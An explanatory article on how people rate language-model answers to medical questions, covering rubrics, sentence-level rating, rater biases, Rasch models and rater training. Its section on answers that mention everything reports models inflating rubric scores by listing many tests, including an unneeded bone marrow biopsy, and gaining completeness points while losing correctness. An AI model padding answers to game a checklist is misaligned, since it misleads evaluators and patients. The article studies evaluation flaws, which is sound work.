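*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through a question about a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly. The patient has a large joint bleed, and his blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment.

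| Criterion | Points | Met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of the missing clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer gets −3 of a possible 25 points, or −0.12, which the scoring rule raises to 0. It loses 20 points for failing to call for help, which misses a positive criterion and meets a negative one. Without the negative criterion, the answer would score 0.28 despite omitting the most urgent step.

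As with averages of several criteria, the weights can decide the winner. If the Accutane list gives 10 points each to the warning about birth defects and the instruction to stop, and 5 to each of the other four criteria, Llama beats the physician by 30 points to 25. If the test before treatment gets 10 points and the instruction to stop gets 5, the result reverses. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its weights without clearly explaining why one criterion matters more than another. *GAPS* instead derives criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. A hospital could also write down its reason for each weight and check whether its conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the weights.

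HealthBench also requires an answer to meet every part of a criterion that has several parts, according to the grading instructions reprinted in *MEDIC* (2024), a medical test suite that now includes HealthBench. The exception is a list introduced by words such as "for example". If a criterion requires stomach and bowel side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that mentions only cramps still meets it. Without that exception, graders could reasonably disagree about how many of the examples an answer needs.

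### Agreement and speed

Google researchers compared yes-or-no criteria with Likert ratings in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar and colleagues, 2025). They replaced broad ratings of answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity with many narrow questions, which they call "precise Boolean" criteria, and then dropped the questions that didn't apply to the case. Raters, both expert and non-expert, agreed with each other more when they used these shortened lists than when they used Likert ratings, and they took about half as long.

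How much time a checklist saves overall depends on how long it takes to prepare. Zheng and colleagues, who wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 medical cases, estimate that a physician needed 8 to 16 hours to prepare a case and that an independent review took another 2 to 4. A team that will test twenty models on the same questions can reuse its lists for each model, but the hospital, which wants to compare two models once, might spend more time writing lists than it saves on rating.

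A yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marked students' answers to economics tasks. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 on a formal yes-or-no check but only 0.17 on a yes-or-no judgment about the argumentation, which was lower than the 0.30 for coherence, rated with four options. Deciding whether an argument is good enough still requires a broad judgment, and having only two options can make it harder, since a rater who finds the argument mediocre has to call it good or bad.

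Some of the gain in agreement can also come from recording less detail. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people made 50 judgments on a five-level scale. Their kappa was 0.68 when the researchers merged the levels into two, but 0.45 or 0.54 (the paper gives both figures) on the original scale. A list of six narrow checks loses less detail because the checks, though simple, together separate many kinds of answer.

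### Rating one sentence at a time

Instead of splitting the criterion, a team can split the answer. Bologna and colleagues tested this with 100 patients' questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They hired six physicians through a freelance platform and divided them into two groups of three, so three people rated each of the 300 answers. The raters had guidelines with definitions and examples, and used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree" for three statements:

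- the answer matches current medical knowledge (correctness);
- it addresses the question (relevance);
- it communicates risks or reasons not to use a treatment (risk disclosure).

In one condition, the physicians judged the answer as a whole. In the other, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences from the same answer, one at a time, with each sentence highlighted in context. The two tasks alternated in blocks to limit order effects.

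The researchers merged the five options into three. They also combined each answer's sentence ratings into a single verdict, counting the answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
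| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Raters can check a fact such as "Accutane is a form of vitamin A" from the sentence alone. Relevance depends on the rest of the answer, because a sentence explaining what retinoids are may be useful background in one answer and padding in another. For risk disclosure, the result depended on how the researchers combined the sentence ratings, so it's unclear whether splitting answers into sentences helped. The problem is often a missing warning, which raters can't mark by highlighting a sentence.

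The improvement for correctness may be smaller than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average sentence-level correctness was 0.99 for physicians, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama, so the raters must have approved almost everything. If 97% of their ratings were favourable, two raters who objected at random would still agree about 94% of the time, and the kappas of about 0.9 correspond to roughly that level of agreement. As in the case of the two pharmacists who never flagged the same answer, a high Randolph's kappa doesn't show that raters found the same errors. A stronger test would include sentences with known mistakes.

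When the raters rated six answers again at the end of the study, they were also less consistent with themselves on sentences, giving the same correctness rating 86.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% for whole answers. Six answers per person are too few to settle whether smaller units make rating more consistent, but the result is a reason not to assume that they always do.

Raters took an average of 239 seconds to judge a whole answer and 460 seconds to judge up to six sentences. They found the sentence method harder to follow but less frustrating, and were about equally confident with both. Bologna and colleagues then checked whether raters needed all six sentences. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with those based on six, and using only three would take about as long as rating the whole answer.

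Rating three sentences per answer may be enough to compare models across many answers, but not to decide whether one answer is safe. If an answer has eight sentences and one is dangerous, a random sample of three will include it 37.5% of the time, and a random sample of six would still leave it out in a quarter of cases. A hospital that wants to approve individual leaflets should have raters read every sentence.

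Rating sentences instead of whole answers also changed the ranking. Physicians' answers came last for correctness when raters judged whole answers, at 0.78 against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama, but had the highest average when raters judged sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook the models' longer answers for more correct ones. Alternatively, raters may have marked the physicians down for omissions, which sentence-level rating can't detect. If so, the whole-answer ratings partly measured completeness, and the hospital would need to decide whether to include completeness in its accuracy score.

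### Rewarding answers that mention everything

When answers earn points mainly for mentioning things, a model can raise its score by writing more. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the blogger allenlimd, makes this objection to a widely quoted study in *Science* in which a language model scored 89% on patient-management cases and physicians scored 34%. One question offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. Ordering an abdominal scan and asking whether the patient had enough to eat each earned one point. In another case, scored on a separate scale, the model listed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The plan still received 1 out of 2, the score for "helpful".

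The scoring alone can't explain the gap between the model and the physicians. The physicians' results came from an earlier study with different graders, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the list, the graders or the model's ability. But a physician who orders only the three tests that matter will get a low score on a list that gives credit for twenty.

Training on checklists makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model to score well on lists of medical criteria. Language-model judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the lists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they assessed overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost almost one for factual correctness, one for relevance and nearly three for conciseness. About 90% of the points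 in these lists were for including something, compared with 76% in HealthBench. The experiment doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and every judge was a model. The effect should also be weaker for a model that hasn't been trained on such lists.

The most obvious way to offset the advantage of longer answers is to subtract points. HealthBench's negative criteria do this for specific faults, and a later version, HealthBench Professional, also penalises length. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system tested on HealthBench Professional, reports a deduction of about 0.03 for every thousand characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 5,000 characters loses about 0.09. This may not be enough to favour short answers. In the same paper, answers below 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, while those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The short answers may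 have differed in other ways, but they had evidently left out details that earned points. A length penalty is also crude, because it deducts as much for a needed explanation as for padding of the same length.

Zheng and colleagues try to stop answers from collecting scattered points. They give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Above that threshold:

credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

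They chose 10 because physicians' answers met an average of 10.2 criteria. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of all criteria, but scored between 17.8% and 32.9% under the new rule.

This rule can favour an inconsistent model over a consistent one. Suppose one model meets 10 criteria in every case, while another meets 15 in half the cases and 5 in the rest. Both meet a third of the criteria on average, but the consistent model scores 0.05 and the inconsistent one 0.14, even though half of its answers fall below the threshold. The rule also does not discourage long answers, because each further criterion met still adds credit. It does address the narrower concern that models could pass on disclaimers and other general points alone. Among the answers that reached the threshold and could have done so that way, only about 1% met none of the criteria specific to the case.

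The physicians' own answers met 34% of the criteria, while two groups of physicians judged that models' answers met 51% and 54%. A count of criteria met can't show whether the models knew more or the physicians wrote only what they thought the reader needed.

### What the author of a list did not foresee

A checklist can cover only the faults and merits its author thought of. No one writing criteria for the Accutane question would think to add "does not recommend a bone marrow biopsy". A general criterion such as "contains no unnecessary advice" would cover that fault, but raters would again have to make the broad judgment that the list was meant to replace, and would probably disagree more as a result.

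Revision can fill some of the gaps. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, physicians review each draft list and report missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked dangers. A language model then rewrites the list, and this repeats until the physicians have no more changes. The physicians also remove criteria that fit the original doctor's reply too closely, so that a different but equally good answer can still score well. The hospital could similarly test its lists on answers from several models, since different models are likely to make different mistakes.

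Raters also need a way to report serious problems that nobody anticipated. The simplest way is to end with the question "Is there anything else in this answer that could harm the patient?" and leave space for an explanation. If several raters report the same problem, the team can add a criterion for it and recheck the earlier answers, so that they meet the same standard as the later ones.

### Qualities of the whole answer

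Some qualities can only be judged in the answer as a whole. Every sentence can be kind while the whole answer is exhausting to read, and a list of six facts can be complete but in an order patients can't follow. The fall in agreement on relevance in the study by Bologna and colleagues is the clearest evidence that raters need the context. One of the physicians in that study found the highlighted sentences tricky to rate because she also had to put them in context.

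Experiments with LLM judges suggest that checklists help with some tasks and not others. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) gave judges lists of yes-or-no questions only for answers on which their earlier verdicts had been inconsistent. This significantly improved the judges' verdicts in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when they picked the better of two answers, but in none when they scored single answers from 1 to 5.

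Some of the questions were only weakly related to people's overall scores, even though they closely resembled criteria that people had written themselves. Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human scoring may be inconsistent. People might also apply a sensible criterion but give it little weight compared with their overall impression of the answer. For single answers, the correlations between human raters' scores were only 0.35 and 0.52, so even a perfect checklist would have matched those scores imperfectly.

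A practical compromise is to choose the rating method separately for each criterion. The hospital could have raters check correctness sentence by sentence, use a list of required warnings for safety, and rate relevance and tone for the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues recommend much the same for correctness and relevance, and suggest that future studies try lists of risks for risk disclosure, where neither of their methods worked well. An overall rating is also worth keeping. If an answer meets nearly every criterion but gets a low overall rating, the team should read it before trusting either score.

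### Revising criteria that cause disagreement

Disagreement can show a team which criteria to rewrite. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 21-question yes-or-no checklist about whether research papers report their statistical methods properly. It compared existing expert verdicts on 38 papers about post-traumatic stress with verdicts from five language models. On some questions the models almost always matched the expert, but on one they did so only about 10% of the time.

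The worst questions tended to be vague or to require something for every case. One asked whether a paper reported the size of each group "for all models tested", meaning statistical models. The language models often answered yes if the paper gave the sizes for one statistical model, while the expert answered yes only if it gave them for all. The researchers split this into one question about the final model and another about all the models. They also added examples to a question about "information about the distribution" of the data, to which the language models had answered yes if a paper gave a few basic statistics.

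Their four rules for revision would suit criteria for model answers too:

- replace vague words with something a rater can observe;
- ask about one thing at a time;
- avoid follow-up questions that begin with "if";
- ask only about what the text can be expected to state.

The hospital team's criterion "explains the risks adequately and when to get help" breaks the first two rules. The team could replace it with two criteria, "says that the drug can cause stomach bleeding" and "says to get urgent help for black stools".

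After the revision, Fleiss' kappa among the expert and the five models rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same papers. That figure mostly reflects agreement among the models, since 10 of the 15 pairs of raters include no human. Agreement between the expert and each model, which is more informative, rose from 0.52 to 0.73 for the best model and from 0.31–0.40 to 0.42–0.52 for the others.

Better wording explains only part of the rise. The researchers also deleted several troublesome questions, which raises average agreement even if the remaining questions work no better. They also converted the expert's old verdicts to fit the new questions instead of asking for new verdicts. On two further sets of papers, where experts answered the new questions from the start, kappa was again about 0.60, but nobody had tried the original wording on those papers.

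Deleting a criterion because raters disagree about it can also make a checklist less useful. The researchers dropped one question partly because few papers reported what it asked about. In a hospital, patients may most need the warnings that models most often omit, so a team should try rewriting a criterion about those warnings before removing it.

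## Rater habits and biases that distort scores

Even with a good checklist, two raters who understand a criterion in the same way can differ in how readily they give a 5, and a whole panel can make the same mistake. Statisticians can find and partly correct habits that differ between raters, but biases that every rater shares are harder to find because they cause no disagreement.

### Severity and leniency

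Karim rates one point lower than Ines on average, which does little harm while both rate every answer. But suppose the team saves money by having only one person rate each answer. Karim gets three of Model B's answers and one of Model A's, and Ines gets the rest.

| Patient's question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 3 (Karim) | 5 (Ines) |
| Contagious with flu | 5 (Ines) | 3 (Karim) |
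| Missed blood pressure tablet | 4 (Ines) | 4 (Karim) |
| Stopping antibiotics | 3 (Ines) | 3 (Karim) |
| Mean | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The models now tie, although Ines and Karim each scored Model B higher when they rated all eight answers. Adding a point to each of Karim's ratings brings the means to 4.00 and 4.50, which are also the means Ines gave. The size of the distortion is easy to work out:

distortion = difference in severity × difference in the severe rater's share of each model's answers

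Here it is 1 × (0.75 − 0.25), or half a point. Adding questions would not help if Karim kept rating three quarters of Model B's answers. Assigning answers to raters at random would even out the shares over a large study, and having each rater score both models' answers to the same question would remove the problem.

Severity also matters when a study uses a pass mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which examined language models as essay markers, notes that a marker's severity can determine which students cross a placement threshold. If the hospital approved every answer rated 4 or above, it would approve seven of the eight answers based on Ines's ratings but only two based on Karim's.

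### Overusing the middle or the ends of the scale

Some raters mostly use the middle options, such as 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this habit centrality, and they call a preference for the ends of the scale extremity. Centrality makes models look more alike than they are. For example, if a rater moves every score halfway toward 3 on a five-point scale, two models that deserve averages of 2 and 4 will get 2.5 and 3.5. Extremity exaggerates the differences between models.

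These habits also change what a single score means. On the hospital's anchored accuracy scale, a rater who never goes below 2 will give a potentially fatal answer a 2, the score for treatable harm, and a team that looks only at answers rated 1 will miss the answer.

A narrow range of scores may reflect the answers rather than a habit of the rater. Jonas gave all four of Model A's answers a 4, and they may all have deserved it. To find out, the team could have him and his colleagues rate some plainly excellent answers and some plainly dangerous ones, and see whether he still stays near 4.

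### Halo

The halo effect is the tendency to let one impression of an answer affect its scores on every criterion. A rater who finds an answer cold might fairly mark it down for empathy, but then also mark it down for accuracy and completeness.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of a halo effect when they asked crowdworkers to check language-model answers for ten kinds of error. As an attention check, they included some answers that the same model had written for a different request. Such answers should fail on relevance, but there is no reason to expect more false statements in them than usual. The raters marked them down for relevance and also for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though the instructions said that correct but irrelevant information should still pass for factuality. Some raters may have misread the criterion,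 but Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a first impression and then found errors to match it.

Dividing quality into many criteria doesn't remove the halo effect. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to judge legal work, cites evidence of it in scoring with detailed rubrics. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated language-model answers on a long list of criteria merged many of them into a few overall judgments. In one round, some judged usefulness by whether the answer was on topic or seemed generally credible.

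The halo effect may not change which model wins, but it makes the scores for individual criteria unreliable. If ratings for accuracy, empathy and clarity all rise and fall together, a developer can't tell which one needs work. This pattern doesn't prove a halo effect, because the criteria might be related in reality; a model that reasons badly may write badly too. A better test is to include a few answers that are kind but wrong and a few that are curt but right. If raters give the kind, wrong answers good marks for accuracy, the team can have them score accuracy for all the answers before they look at empathy, or give the two criteria to different people.

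### How the Rasch model separates severity from quality

Adding a point to all of Karim's ratings is a crude correction because it would turn a 5 into a 6 and assumes that one point means the same everywhere on the scale. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by modeling the odds of choosing one option over the next. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, each rater has their own thresholds. The table shows how to calculate the logarithm of the odds of a 4 against a 3 for one answer, using invented values.

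| Term | What it captures | Ines | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | How good the answer is, whoever rates it | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Difficulty | How hard it is for any answer to score well on this criterion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severity | How harsh the rater is across all answers | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | How reluctant the rater is to move from 3 to 4 in particular | 0 | 0 |
| Quality minus the other three | | 1.5 | 0 |

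The logarithm is natural, so a result of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1. Ines is about 4.5 times as likely to give the answer a 4 as a 3, while Karim is equally likely to give either. The team observes only the ratings, so a program estimates the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds by finding the values that make those ratings most probable.

The thresholds reveal centrality. Take an answer for which quality minus difficulty and severity comes to 1. A rater with thresholds at −2 and 2 on either side of the middle option is 2.7 times as likely to give it a 3 as a 4. A rater with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 is 1.6 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3. Widely spaced thresholds therefore mean that a rater sticks to the middle, and the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds serves as a measure of this. (The paper also has a sentence that links avoiding the ends to closely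 spaced thresholds, which contradicts its own measure.)

The same arithmetic shows why raters must share some answers. If Ines rated only Model A and Karim only Model B, the program could raise both Karim's severity and the quality of all Model B's answers by 1 without changing the predicted ratings.

Several ratings per answer aren't enough to prevent this. If one trio of raters scores all of Model A's answers and another trio scores all of Model B's, every answer has three ratings, but no shared answers connect the trios. The connection can be indirect. If Ines and Jonas share some answers, and Jonas and Karim share others, the program can compare Ines with Karim through Jonas. The estimates become steadier as raters share more answers.

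### Reanalysing ratings of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to the news summaries mentioned earlier, using 6,312 ratings published by OpenAI. The 15 raters had scored coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each out of 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models that are old and small by today's standards, but also human writers and a simple rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

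For the 371 summaries that at least two people rated, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. The two accuracy scores were identical 68.5% of the time, so kappa was low partly because most scores were 7s.

Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources, which suggests that this person kept to the middle of the scale.

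Correcting for these habits changed the ranking. By average rating, T5 was the best language model, followed by a model trained on news summaries and a larger model trained with human feedback. After the correction, that human-feedback model and a smaller one took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the larger model's summaries.

Some of the change in ranking came from no longer treating the ratings as evenly spaced numbers, rather than from adjusting for rater severity. When the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model that allowed for uneven steps on the scale but ignored who gave each rating, the larger human-feedback model moved from third to second.

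The new ranking is a good reason to doubt the old one, but not strong enough to replace it. Many summaries had ratings from only one person, and some estimates of raters' habits rest on very few scores. More seriously, the researchers fitted the model separately to each source, because a single model of all the sources would not produce stable estimates. Each fit measures a rater's severity only relative to the other people who rated that source, so it could not detect whether all of them were harsh. The paper doesn't explain how it put the 19 sets of results on a common scale. Nobody checked the new ranking against outside evidence of quality, and the authors describe the work as a proof of concept.

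The Rasch model also makes assumptions that real raters may break. It assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every answer, so its severity estimate would be misleading for someone who is harsh only towards chatty answers. It also assumes that the criteria all reflect one underlying quality. The summary ratings passed checks of this assumption, and the four criteria agreed closely. But halo would produce the same pattern, because a rater who judges everything by one impression gives similar scores on all four criteria even if they describe different qualities.

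The hospital's 24 ratings are too few for a Rasch analysis, so its best protection is still to have every rater score both models.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal shared biases

Raters can agree on a mistake, as with the warfarin answer, and a Rasch analysis would not reveal it either. If Ines, Jonas and Karim all add a point to answers that sound confident, none of them looks more severe or lenient than the others, and the extra point raises the Rasch estimates of those answers' quality.

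A shared bias can even make raters look more reliable. For the hospital's ratings, the variance between answers was 0.26, out of a total of 0.80, which gave an ICC of 0.33. If half the answers sound confident, regardless of their quality, the extra point adds about 0.25 to the variance between answers. The ICC rises to 0.51 ÷ 1.05, or 0.49, because the raters are responding to the same irrelevant feature. Yang, Chen and colleagues also point out that high agreement can come from surface cues that have little to do with quality.

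To find a bias that raters share, researchers have to change only the suspected feature of an answer, or compare the ratings with a more careful check.

### Confident tone

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and answering "how to" questions. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

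| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by error rate in the opposite order to the authors. They saw the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the authors found the most. The crowdworkers flagged errors at about a tenth of the authors' rate in authoritative answers and at more than half the authors' rate in cautious ones.

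Ordinary checks would have given little cause for concern. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers judging similar answers had an agreement of 0.64 on factual errors by Gwet's AC1, which the authors considered good. But AC1 stays high when nearly all raters choose the same option, and here nearly all of them chose "no error".

The authors' percentages come from about 60 answers for each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only a couple of answers. The authors were also testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their judgments weren't strictly unbiased. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These weaknesses don't explain why crowdworkers found more errors in the cautious answers, which contained fewer.

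Complex language had less effect. Crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in technical language, while the authors found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively. The crowdworkers missed most errors in both kinds of answer, but technical language did not clearly make them miss more.

The five models are now obsolete, and current ones make far fewer simple mistakes. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), which included answers from GPT-4o, reports that people still trust overconfident models too much. In *Plausibility as Failure*, raters treated the number of references in an answer as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

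Newer evidence shows that human raters aren't swayed by every superficial cue. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested the effect of adding a marker to an answer, such as an appeal to authority or to majority opinion, without changing the answer itself. Raters' average judgments of the answer's facts, logic, completeness and overall quality stayed within 0.30 points of the neutral midpoint. This doesn't contradict the 2023 experiment, because the paper describes its result as evidence about competent raters, and a label attached to an answer is easier to ignore than a confident tone that runs through every sentence.

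The hospital could run its own small test. A pharmacist could write a confident and a cautious version of each of ten answers, a few of them with known errors, keeping the medical content identical between versions. The team could then give each version to different raters. If the confident versions score higher for accuracy, tone is affecting the scores.

### Length

Longer answers often get better ratings. In the 2023 study, overall scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which had people compare the answers of speech models, measured a significant length bias of 12.9% among human judges and 17.3% among language-model judges. This preference isn't always a mistake, because longer answers can cover more, and the better models may have said more that was useful.

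Experiments that change the length of a given answer are more informative, but their results differ. In the rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, features such as length and jargon had a weak negative correlation with people's preferences. Length may matter more when raters are short of time and can't check the content. Extra useful detail should raise an answer's score for completeness but not for accuracy, so a team that sees accuracy scores rise with length should check some of the long answers line by line.

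### Order

When raters compare two answers, some may favour the one they see first. In *MTalk-Bench*, human judges showed almost no such bias (−1.76), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, favoured the answer on top by 4.74%.

Even a modest preference for the first answer can produce a false winner if one model always comes first. Suppose two models are equally good and raters pick the first answer 55% of the time. If Model A is first in all 400 comparisons, it will win about 220 of them, which is just enough for a standard test to call it significantly better. If each model comes first in half the comparisons, the preference cancels out. Shuffling the order takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even when a team doesn't know whether its raters have this bias.

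The order of the questions on the rating form also affects scores. Hosking and colleagues had one group check answers for specific errors before giving an overall score, and another group give only the overall score. The first group's overall scores followed those errors more closely. The hospital should therefore ask for the overall rating first if it wants an unprompted impression, or last if it wants raters to take the criteria into account. Overall scores from studies that ask in different orders may not be comparable.

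### Knowing who wrote the answer

Raters who know which model wrote an answer may let the model's reputation influence their scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description of it. The description was accurate for a third of them, named a stronger model for another third, and named a weaker model for the rest.

Before starting the tasks, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of people's work depended on which model they had actually used, and how the model was described had no significant effect. How much people changed their minds about the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, and was unrelated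 to how well they had done.

These people were rating a tool they had used, which leaves more room for expectations than rating an answer against a guideline. Studies of written text give mixed results. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people which of two passages better matched a literary style. They chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5% when swapped labels attributed it to the human. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports similar results from several experiments, including one where people preferred AI-written answers until they learned who had written them.

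By contrast, *Know Your Author* (2026) found that labeling short stories "human" or "AI" had no significant effect on their ratings. Stories averaged 4.72 with a "human" label, 4.52 with an "AI" label and 4.37 with no label. But each group had roughly 85 people, so the study could not rule out a difference of about 0.6 points between the two labels.

The usual protection is blinding, or hiding the source of each answer from the raters. Tam and colleagues checked how many of the 142 health-care studies in their review had done this.

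| Blinding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Raters did not know the source | 41 (29%) |
| Raters knew the source | 20 (14%) |
| The paper gave no information | 80 (56%) |

The counts add up to 141, so one study is missing. Some of the 80 may have blinded their raters without reporting it, but a reader has to treat their scores as open to this bias.

It is difficult to say how much blinding changes medical ratings. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians judged 99% of a model's citations relevant when they knew the source and 86% when they didn't. But the two sets of ratings covered different answers, because physicians had generated the unblinded answers themselves and other people had generated the blinded ones. Most of the gap came from one model's poor results in the blinded set. A proper test would have both groups rate the same answers.

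Blinding can also fail. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rated messages to patients in online therapy without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They guessed correctly more often than chance, especially for the messages written by people. Removing the headings and stock phrases that reveal a model would change what the hospital is testing, because patients would see them. The hospital can instead leave the answers intact, ask raters at the end to guess the source of each one, and check whether the scores vary with the guesses.

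### When the experts are wrong and the model is right

Many studies compare a model's answers with a reference answer that experts wrote. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer gets a low score. Suppose the hospital's reference sheet gives a maximum dose that the manufacturer lowered last year, and Model B gives the new one. All three raters will mark the answer as a dangerous error, and their perfect agreement will make it seem certain that Model B was wrong.

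As models improve, errors in the reference solutions account for a growing share of the models' apparent errors. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from the specialist who supplied it. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and other tools, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's.

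In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem in existing tests. They took the 250 questions in four of these tests for which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked physicists to find the cause.

| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
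| Real error by the model | 12 |

Most of the grader's mistakes came from automatic rules that could not recognise a correct formula written in a different form. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions came from experts, faulty questions and references accounted for 86 of the 98 rejected questions, and real errors for 8. On another test written by experts, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

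A faulty question can't show whether the model was right or wrong. An ambiguous question, for example, may have several defensible answers. The model had failed these 250 questions every time, so the table doesn't show how common faults are across the tests as a whole.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the score but never lower it. If a model makes the same mistake as the expert, its answer is marked right and nobody rechecks it. The people doing the recheck have also often seen the model's answer, and a fluent explanation might persuade them. Physicists can guard against this by redoing the calculation, but a pharmacist reading a plausible paragraph about drug interactions has no equivalent check.

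The hospital should therefore recheck a random sample of the answers that matched the reference as well as those that didn't. The pharmacist doing the recheck should work out the correct answer from the current drug guidance before seeing either version.

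## Training and calibrating raters

A team trains its raters so that they all apply the guideline in the same way. Training can teach all three of the hospital's raters to look for missing warnings, or show Karim that he scores lower than his colleagues. Researchers use "training" for anything from a page of instructions to weeks of practice, so readers can't tell from the phrase "trained raters" how much training the raters had.

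### Methods of training

In the simplest method, instruction, raters read the criteria and anchors or hear someone explain them. Worked examples add answers that the team has already scored, with the reasons for each score. Without the reasons, a rater who sees that the paracetamol answer got a 1 might assume that it gives the wrong dose, when the problem is that it leaves out the warning about cold and flu remedies.

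In calibration, raters score the same practice answers separately, then compare their scores and discuss the differences. This can expose gaps in the guideline that its writers missed. Suppose the guideline tells raters to mark down answers that lack an "important" warning. Ines counts only warnings about fatal risks, while Karim also counts warnings about less serious ones. Rereading the guideline might not reveal this difference, but discussing the first answer they scored differently would.

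A qualification test keeps out people who can't do the task. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) had people judge language models' feedback on short stories. Candidates first completed a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled.

Raters who pass a test at the start may still do worse later, because they get tired or slowly change their standards, which researchers call drift. If Ines rates Model A's answers in the first week and Model B's in the third, and becomes half a point stricter in between, Model A has an unfair half-point advantage. Mixing the two models' answers throughout the study prevents this. To detect drift, the team can include answers that Ines has rated before, or answers whose scores experts have agreed on.

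*Help Me Write a Story* checked each rater's agreement with the others after every batch, along with their typical time per story and how much that time varied. It then graded the work of unusual raters by hand, and had other people redo about 360 responses from those who failed. Grading by hand is important because a rater who disagrees with the others may be right. If Karim were the only rater to give the warfarin answer a 1, a check on agreement alone would flag him and pass the two colleagues who missed the error.

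### The QUEST cycle

Tam and colleagues combine several of these methods in QUEST, the framework for human evaluation that they propose in their review of health-care studies. Its training cycle works as follows:

1. The team drafts a guideline.
2. It trains the raters to use the guideline.
3. The raters independently score a small sample of answers.
4. The team calculates agreement, and the raters discuss the answers on which they differed.
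5. The team revises the guideline.
6. The raters train on the new version and rate again, until they reach a target such as a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, which is itself only a convention.

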